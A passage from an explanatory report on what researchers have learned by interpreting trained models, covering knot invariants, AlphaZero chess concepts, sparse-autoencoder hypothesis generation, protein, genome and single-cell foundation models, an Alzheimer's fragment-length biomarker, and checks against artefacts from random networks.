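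Software generated their data, which included about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million larger random ones. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline, and it was never off by more than 2. This showed that the signature was related to the geometric invariants, but did not show how.

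To find out, the researchers measured how sensitive the network's error L was to each input, averaged over the dataset X:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

Three numbers stood out, and a new network that received only those three did as well as the original. They describe a parallelogram that comes from the geometry close to the knot. One of its sides is a real number λ and the other is a complex number μ, which accounts for two of the three values. The mathematicians in the team combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle:

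$$\text{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right) = \frac{\lambda\, \mathrm{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}.$$

The slope is roughly twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, the slope is −18.6 and the signature is −8. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope captured everything useful the network had found.

The team first conjectured that the difference between the slope and twice the signature σ is at most a fixed multiple of the knot's volume (the volume of the space around it in hyperbolic geometry), plus a constant. This was false, although several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians suspected that certain braided knots might violate the bound, generated about 36,000 of them, and found counterexamples.

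Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain why volume alone can't bound the gap between a knot's slope and twice its signature. Adding q full twists to three strands that run side by side in the same direction, twisting all three together, changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q. The gap therefore grows by about one with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit however large q becomes. The network's test accuracy did not reveal this problem, because the test knots came from the same collection as the training knots.

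The repaired statement adds the injectivity radius, which becomes small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop, as it does after many twists. The mathematicians proved that some constant c exists such that, for every knot with this kind of geometry,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\, \frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}.$$

Once a theorem is proved, it needs no further validation. This theorem is also about knots themselves, so there is no gap between the data and the world. Davies and colleagues used the theorem to obtain results in other parts of topology, and proved a second version that replaces the injectivity radius with corrections for the short loops.

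How much the network contributed is disputed. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis divides the project into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning. Those two showed that the signature was predictable and reduced the inputs to three. People chose the original invariants, invented the slope, suspected that there were counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were about a dozen inputs and millions of examples. That seems right, though nobody had found the relationship that way, even in a heavily studied field. One widely used table of small knots lists the real part of μ without its sign, which would have hidden much of the pattern.

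Even less of the credit belongs to the representation itself, because the sensitivity measure tracks how inputs affect the error and nobody examined the hidden layers. The network also never stated a conjecture, unlike later AI systems that state and prove results.

The same project's other result makes a better case for machine learning. It concerns symmetric groups, the ways of rearranging a set of objects. Each pair of rearrangements has a graph, with up to 362,880 nodes in this data, and a short polynomial. Mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that the graph alone determines the polynomial. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients from the graph with reasonable accuracy. When the researchers looked at which parts of the graphs most affected its predictions, they found one type of edge more often than they expected, although the network had not been given the edge types.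 This led them to a way of splitting the graph, and they proved that the polynomial can be calculated from at least one such split. They then conjectured that any split of this kind works, and checked about three million cases.

Davis accepts that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network here. But the researchers had designed it around known methods for calculating the polynomials, so it relied on a good deal of existing expert knowledge. Each model in the project took at most several hours to train on a single graphics processor, so the mathematicians' time presumably cost more than the computing.

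### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) read a network's activations to look for concepts that no expert had named. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network predicts the outcome of a game and the moves that its own search will favour, and each round of play provides new targets for both. The study therefore supports the idea that people can extract knowledge from a model, but not the other half of microscope AI, which is that a model can learn such knowledge from a dataset.

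AlphaZero's search looks ahead along many possible lines of play. The researchers took positions where the search clearly preferred one line to another, and recorded the network's activations along both. They then looked for a direction in the activations that scored the preferred line above the other at every step, while using as few of the activations as possible. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. Each direction was a candidate concept, and positions that scored highly on it served as examples. Unlike a probe, this method didn't require the researchers to specify the concept in advance.

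Most candidates were no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- For teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on a concept's examples, then tested whether it now chose the same moves as the full version in other positions with the same concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- For novelty, they compared the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce with those that human games produce. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it better than directions from human games. This removed a further 27.1%.

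About 24 of every 1,000 candidates passed the first filter, and 17 or 18 passed both. Using a weaker network as the pupil was sensible because it let the researchers discard nearly all of them before taking up a grandmaster's time. The method relies on the assumption that a person can also learn what a network can learn from examples.

Four top grandmasters tested the remaining concepts. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, which is reasonable given AlphaZero's strength, but the study didn't test whether the players won more games. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear whether they learned the particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style.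 A group that studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without using the concepts would have helped distinguish the two.

The representation contributed much more here than it did to the knot results, since both the concepts and the evidence of their novelty came from activations. It is less clear that the result counts as knowledge in the sense used in this report. The grandmasters could use the concepts without the model, but they learned them from examples rather than from a statement that somebody else could check. A journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for meaningful new concepts to finding a needle in a haystack.

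Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give another reason to search a model without starting from named human concepts. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. They take this to mean that the deeper layers, which drive the model's strong play, develop representations unlike people's. Alternatively, the model may use the human concepts early and not need to keep them.

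### What gets a headline clicked

Social scientists often want to know which properties of a collection of texts are associated with an outcome. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a method for this and tested it on three collections. One contained pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown visitors one or the other at random and recorded the clicks. The others were restaurant reviews labelled with star ratings and US Congress speeches labelled with the speaker's party.

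The predictor behind the method was an existing OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the embeddings of the texts from a few active features each. It never sees the outcome.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
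3. Show a language model texts that activate a feature strongly and weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this three times and keep the label that best predicts which other texts activate the feature.

Each label is a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. Movva and colleagues also proved a result about how much a hypothesis can lose in the third step. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. For a feature that is rarely active, the result is roughly

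$$S(\text{label}) \gtrsim S(\text{feature}) - \big(1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})\big).$$

If a feature makes a difference of 0.20 and its label has precision and recall of 0.95, the label must make a difference of at least about 0.15. If precision and recall are 0.80, the formula guarantees no minimum difference. No significant headline hypothesis made a difference of more than 0.26, so the guarantee is useful only when labels are very accurate, and the researchers were right to test the labels directly.

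For that test, another language model marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. The researchers then ran a regression on all 20 hypotheses at once and counted those still significant after correcting for multiple tests. A hypothesis that merely repeated another would tend to fail. The researchers compared their method with three others: BERTopic, which groups texts into topics; NLParam, which trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units; and HypoGeniC, which shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses.

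| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost and time for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

For the speeches, this comes to about 9 cents for each hypothesis that held up, not counting the cost of testing it or of training the OpenAI models. The autoencoder was cheap because it only had to cover one collection of texts, not all of language, so about a thousand features were enough. The two expensive methods used at most 20,000 training examples to keep costs down. All the methods relied on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, so a current model might do better at proposing hypotheses directly. HypoGeniC predicted the star ratings slightly better than the autoencoder,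 but its best hypotheses were ones like "expresses disappointment", which nearly restates the rating. The autoencoder's included mentions of food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

Some of the findings also seem to be new. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. In a larger run, the autoencoder method produced 100 hypotheses about the speeches. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 remained so after the researchers controlled for the phrases. All 15 headline findings also held up after the researchers controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study that had used language models. The hypotheses about speeches are easier to understand than the phrases. The phrase "oil companies" is associated with Democrats, but it doesn't show what they think of oil companies. The matching hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them.

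In materials science, the word vectors already contained the link between a compound and "thermoelectric", but here the OpenAI embeddings presumably contained nothing about Upworthy's clicks, which were added only in the regression. The model had learned a good set of properties for describing texts, and the knowledge came from applying these to new data. The autoencoder still made a difference, because BERTopic used the same embeddings and found about half as many significant hypotheses.

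The findings are associations between features of headlines, such as surprise, and clicks. Upworthy randomly chose which headline a visitor saw, so the headlines caused any differences in clicks between them. But two headlines could differ in several ways at once, and nobody randomly added surprise to one while keeping the rest the same.

In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues draw partly on this work to reach much the same conclusion as Google DeepMind's team, that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody has listed. Others have applied the same idea to chatbot output. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports, for example, that answers from the open model GPT-OSS-120B contained tables much more often than those from a Qwen3 model.

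Later work has mostly improved the statistics. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates very many hypotheses and tests them all together. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step so that researchers can account for other variables when selecting features. For instance, Republicans might criticise government spending more than Democrats do in speeches about welfare, but less in speeches about defence. Researchers who ran a regression on all the speeches together could then find no difference between the parties and discard the feature.

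## What has been learned from models of biological data?

A model trained on DNA or proteins can only produce more DNA or proteins. It can't answer questions, even unreliably, as a language model can, so anyone who wants to know what it has learned has to look inside it or experiment with its predictions. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, call this "studying the model to study the biology". Biologists keep large databases of what they know about genes and proteins, which makes it easy to check whether a feature corresponds to something known.

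### Features for known parts of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, was trained to predict hidden letters in millions of natural sequences, without any information about what the proteins do. But evolution tends to preserve the parts of a protein that matter most to its function, so recognising those parts helps a model predict their letters.

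In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. Each of its six layers has 320 neurons, which they expanded into 10,240 features. They compared every feature with 433 concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database. They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.5.

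Simon and Zou calculated recall generously, counting a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. One feature is active on only two amino acids in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 when counted by amino acid and 1 when counted by domain. Counting by domain is reasonable for a feature that reliably marks the domain, but it increases the number of matches.

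In the best layer, 2,548 features (25%) matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons (14%) in any layer. The features matched 143 different concepts, and the neurons matched 15. When the researchers shuffled the model's parameters and trained new autoencoders, no feature matched any of the biological concepts, though hundreds still matched single amino acids. The biological matches therefore depend on what the model learned. Simon and Zou also showed in one case that the model uses its features. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and strengthening a collagen feature on one glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine three positions later.

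Larger models have features for more known concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features from an ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts (49%), compared with 15% to 20% for the smallest model. Biologists can also now search some features' activations without running the model. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), the developers of ESMC, a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters, have released a dictionary of 16,384 features, and the features' activations on 6.8 billion proteins are public.

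Across the layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, fewer than 20% of features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest could be new biology, known biology missing from the list of concepts, or nothing of interest. Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label 1,200 features, and its predictions from the labels had a median correlation of 0.72 with the features' activity on other proteins. But Claude's input also included Swiss-Prot's notes on each protein, so many of its labels may restate what biologists had already written.

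Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the protein database Swiss-Prot. One feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a family of enzymes that cut other proteins. In both cases, biologists already knew the information missing from Swiss-Prot. Another feature suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar compound. Swiss-Prot had no binding sites on record for most of these enzymes, and confirming the suggested sites would take further work.

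### Starting from a property instead of a list

Comparing features with a list can only identify those that match something on it. Adams and colleagues instead trained linear probes to predict a property of whole proteins from the features of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, then examined the features with the largest weights. For proteins found in the cell nucleus, these included features for nuclear localisation signals, which direct proteins there. One kind of signal has two clusters of the amino acids lysine and arginine with 10 to 12 other amino acids between them, and its feature activated on both clusters despite the varying gap. Biologists already knew about these signals, but Adams and colleagues argue that if they hadn't, the result would have been a strong hypothesis to test. This seems fair, because the proteins' locations were the only labels used to train the probe.

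The same method can show that a prediction depends on something simple. Probes that predict the temperature at which proteins lose their shape relied mostly on features for single amino acids, such as glutamine, which is less common in heat-stable proteins. Counting the amino acids in each protein would reveal the same pattern. This reliance on simple features helps explain why larger protein models are no better at predicting heat stability.

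Some predictive features had no explanation. One that helped to identify membrane proteins is active on runs of the amino acid alanine, whose role in these proteins is unclear. Adams and colleagues suggest that the feature could reflect an undiscovered mechanism, but it could equally come from biased training data or from flaws in the autoencoder or ESM-2. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a 2026 paper on small antibodies, describes more specific candidates for undiscovered mechanisms. Its features for heat stability picked out amino acids that biologists know to be stabilising and others that nobody had characterised.

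Most of what these models learn is probably about evolution rather than physics. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) studied how ESM-2 predicts structure and reached the conclusion in the title. Such statistics can still be quite informative about function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) reports that the more positions at which a mutation silences a known feature, the more function the protein loses in laboratory tests. The researchers hadn't trained the features on those tests. This is better evidence than a match with a database, because the tests measured the effects of changing the protein.

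### A virus feature in a genome model

The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter of DNA in genomes from across the tree of life. The institute and Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and found features for genes, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches, and for shapes in the proteins that the DNA encodes. The features for coding stretches also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data.

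One feature is active on prophages (viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome) and on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the stored pieces, so the model seems to detect the place where bacteria store viral DNA rather than memorising particular viruses.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. Its score is impressive because an autoencoder found the feature without labels. But the best standard tool for finding prophages scored about 0.79, so a biologist who only wants to locate them has no reason to use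 the feature.

The benchmark also produced some possible discoveries. At least two genome models flagged each of 305 regions that were missing from the published annotations. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and judged 22 likely viruses and 92 possible ones. Most of the others had only a weak viral signal or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. One of the strongest candidates contains genes for a virus's head and tail and for bursting its host. These regions came from the models' predictions, though, so finding them didn't require interpreting a feature.

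### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Some of the letters in this DNA carry a chemical tag called a methyl group, and the pattern of tags differs between cell types, so a blood sample contains clues about which cells are dying. Pleiades, a foundation model from the company Prima Mente, was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, some of it from blood. Each token is either a DNA letter or a methyl group. The largest version has 7 billion parameters.

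Prima Mente trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from the activations of Pleiades. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The classifier combined the activations for many DNA fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combined those summaries into one for each person.

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described how researchers investigated what the classifier relied on:

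1. They trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. It encoded the length and methylation of each fragment accurately, and its place in the genome less well.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, then used gradients to measure how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
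3. They examined how Pleiades represents length. The activations formed a U-shaped curve whose bend stood out at certain lengths, most clearly at 167 letters.
4. They built a much simpler classifier that used fragment lengths and did not need Pleiades.

DNA fragments in blood are most often about 167 letters long because of the way proteins package DNA. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 letters wrap around each protein spool, and another protein holds about 20 more. The spools protect this DNA from the enzymes that cut up the rest.

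For the simple classifier, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. This gave 2,478 candidate measures, about 30 for each of the 81 people in the training data. To reduce the risk of choosing measures that only looked useful by chance, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of these people and kept the 11 measures that were selected at least 90 times. They then tested the resulting classifier on 25 people from another cohort.

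They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. If there are n_P patients with scores s_i and n_H healthy people with scores s_j, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_P\, n_H} \sum_{i=1}^{n_P} \sum_{j=1}^{n_H} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the patient scores higher and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect test gives 1.

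| What the classifier uses | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are very wide because 25 people provide so few comparisons. If 12 of them were patients, there would be 156 pairs, and a single patient could change the AUROC by up to 0.08. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to excellent. It overlaps a lot with methylation's, so the results are only weak evidence that length works better.

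Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might be predictive because it correlates with a confounder or with how the samples were collected, rather than with the disease. The second cohort makes this less likely. It differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample handling, so a quirk of one cohort would probably not have carried over to the other. The classifier also scored only 0.51 at distinguishing people with Parkinson's disease from people without it, which suggests that it doesn't detect brain disease in general. But patients could still differ from healthy people in the same irrelevant way in both Alzheimer's cohorts.

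Reading Pleiades helped the researchers choose which of many measurable properties to try first. This was useful because they had expected methylation to matter most, and Goodfire itself presents the work as a way to prioritise hypotheses. But fragment length can be measured without a foundation model, and its link to Alzheimer's came from the 81 people rather than from the 1.9 trillion tokens, much as the link between surprise and clicks came from Upworthy's records.

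The idea also had partial precedents. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared fragment lengths in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a September 2025 review, had already discussed fragment patterns as possible markers of neurodegenerative disease. Goodfire makes the narrower claim that nobody had systematically applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's.

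Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire advertises its services on the page *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, which calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer that needed to narrow down its signals as it worked toward regulatory approval.

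Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results seem to have appeared since. Meanwhile, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a protein-based blood test in August 2026 for people as young as 40 with cognitive symptoms, as Thompson (2026) reports in *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40*. The test measures amyloid and tau, two proteins with well-known links to Alzheimer's disease. A DNA test would therefore have to add something to the protein tests. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that combining the two kinds of marker works well, but that result is for Pleiades, not the simple length classifier.

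### Genes that are active together

Cells in the same body have nearly the same genes but differ in how active each gene is. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models, each trained on gene activity in about 30 million single cells. They learned by predicting part of a cell's gene activity from the rest.

Biologists want to know which genes control which. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. Suppose transcription factor A turns on genes B and C. B and C will then tend to be active in the same cells, which is called co-expression, and a model can predict the activity of either one from the other. But silencing B would not affect C, because B does not control C.

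In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an autoencoder on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. This took one researcher and an Apple computer, so reading what a model learned need not be expensive. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in five databases of gene functions and interactions. For example, one feature covers genes that are active when a cell prepares to divide. Removing a feature from Geneformer typically changed the predictions for that feature's own genes 2.4 times as much as those for other genes. The test on scGPT found no such difference, but it used placeholder values instead of real gene activity.

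To look for evidence of genes controlling other genes, Kendiukhov used data from an experiment that had silenced genes one at a time. Of 100 silenced genes, 92 changed at least one feature in Geneformer. The 100 included 48 transcription factors with known targets, but the changed features matched the targets for only three of them. With an autoencoder trained on a wider range of tissues, the number rose to five, but none of the original three was among them, which suggests that many of the matches were due to chance.

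The test may have missed some real knowledge of regulation, because the database of targets is incomplete and silencing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which left little to compare. But a second method gave a similar result. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the effects of removing features agreed in direction with the gene-silencing data 56.4% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes in both papers that the models encode co-expression rather than causes.

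The models' predictions point the same way. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then asked for predictions about the other pairs. One of the baselines simply added the two single effects together:

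$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{\varnothing},$$

where y_A and y_B are the cell's gene activity after changing A or B alone, and y_∅ is its activity when nothing has changed. All seven models had larger errors than this sum. A second test concerned genes whose effects the models had never seen in training. None of the models in that test consistently did better than predicting the average result of the training experiments. A model that had learned which genes control which should have been able to do better.

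Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned something useful that their predictions did not reflect. They extracted the numbers that scGPT and another foundation model use to represent each gene, and gave them to a simple linear model. It did not consistently predict better with these than with numbers calculated from the training experiments alone. Data from similar experiments on another type of cell did improve its predictions. So data from interventions seem to have been more useful than observations of millions of undisturbed cells.

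Other groups have found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* reports that plain averages did about as well as scGPT and two other methods across ten datasets. However, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately left out of its training data. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, also points to newer benchmarks that include measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

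Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, compare these results with the more successful work on proteins. They argue that interpretability describes the model rather than the world, and that models often fail to learn the mechanisms researchers hope to find, as when a network predicted orbits without representing gravity. But the comparison is partly between different tests. Geneformer did quite well at matching known groups of genes, a test similar to the one Simon and Zou used on ESM-2, and badly at predicting the effects of interventions. Protein models may have an advantage at the second task because harmful mutations tend to die out, so natural sequences contain some evidence about which changes break a protein. Measurements of undisturbed cells probably contain less such evidence.

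### Which findings are discoveries?

A rediscovery is a finding that biologists had already established by other means, and it is evidence that a tool works. A hypothesis is a claim that no one has yet established, specific enough that an experiment could show it is wrong. It becomes a confirmed discovery once it has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false, using new evidence.

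| Finding | Stage reached | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding sites, motifs and localisation signals in ESM-2 | Rediscovery | Already established |
| Missing Nudix label | Rediscovery, though new to Swiss-Prot | Already in InterPro |
| Binding sites in bacterial enzymes | Hypothesis | Laboratory tests of binding |
| Prophage feature in Evo 2 | Rediscovery | Already established |
| 22 likely viruses in bacterial genomes | Hypothesis with support from their genes | Laboratory tests for a working virus |
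| Fragment length in Alzheimer's disease | Hypothesis with support from one small test | Larger cohorts |
| Groups of related genes in Geneformer and scGPT | Rediscovery | Already established |

None of these is a confirmed discovery yet. The alanine feature isn't quite a hypothesis, because nobody has proposed what the runs of alanine do. The Alzheimer's finding is furthest along, because it is a clear claim that has passed a test on new people, but the test was too small to settle it. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so reducing it from 0.39 to 0.10 would take about 15 times as many people, or nearly 400. A study of that size could show whether fragment length is reliably associated with a diagnosis. Finding out whether the disease itself changes the fragments would also take laboratory experiments.

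## When does a finding about a model count as knowledge about the world?

When a feature of a protein model matches a database entry, biologists have already done the work that connects it to real proteins. For a new finding, somebody still has to do that work, which takes several inferences that can each fail independently.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. Researchers find a feature that seems to be active for people who have had several blood-sugar tests, and the model predicts that these people are more likely to develop diabetes. The researchers could draw five conclusions, each stronger than the last.

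| Conclusion | What could make it false | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to repeated blood-sugar tests | It is an artefact of the tool | Try the tool on an untrained network, and run it again from a new starting point |
| The model relies on the feature to predict diabetes | The information is present but unused | Change the feature and see whether the prediction changes |
| In the records, people with repeated tests develop diabetes more often | The model has learned something wrong | Check the records of patients left out of training |
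| The same is true of people elsewhere | The hospital has unusual patients or habits | Collect data from other hospitals |
| Repeated testing causes diabetes | Something else leads to both | Run an experiment, or adjust for other causes |

The last conclusion is clearly wrong, but the others could all be true. A doctor deciding whom to watch closely needs only the association, while someone who wants to prevent diabetes needs a cause.

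A later test can also make up for an earlier failure. Once mathematicians had proved the theorem about knots, it no longer mattered whether the network had relied on the three inputs that suggested it. A mistake about the model therefore mostly wastes effort on false leads, which is less serious than leaving people with a false belief about the world.

### Plausible features from untrained networks

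Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), AI research has many similar results. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random.

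In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge which highlighted words had activated each feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. When the researchers replaced every word of the input with fresh random noise, the labels performed near chance.

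Random networks can do this well because a lot of the structure is already in the text. A network with random parameters still responds to the word "trainers" in a fairly consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. One feature from an untrained model was active on exactly that word, whether the text was about tennis coaches or shoes. To distinguish such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

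$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where p_i is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active on only one token scores 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3. In trained models this measure rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random copies it tended to stay lower.

Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders can find things in a trained network that a random one lacks. They cite earlier work on chess models and a one-layer language model, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones. The protein model ESM-2 also passed a check of this kind. After Simon and Zou shuffled its parameters, none of its features matched a biological concept. The problem is therefore mainly the labelling score, which measures how easily someone can describe a feature, not whether training produced it.

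In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is worrying for anyone hoping to discover something unfamiliar, which will often be rare in the data. But the test was in one respect harsher than one on a real model would be. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in 4,096, so the directions interfered with each other much more.

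The same researchers also trained autoencoders on a Gemma 2 model while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of precise edits to the model. In the mildest version, each feature's direction could move as long as its overlap with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. That still leaves room to learn, because such a direction can have a learned component of up to

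$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6.$$

So the autoencoders were less random than they sound. But researchers often count two features as the same if they overlap by at least 0.7, and by that standard none of these features had changed from its random starting point.

### Different runs, different features

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine autoencoders on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. Two of them shared only 42% of their features, and about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

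Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in another run responded to letters inside longer words, often in other languages. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would not have seen the legal feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a full list of the features the model uses.

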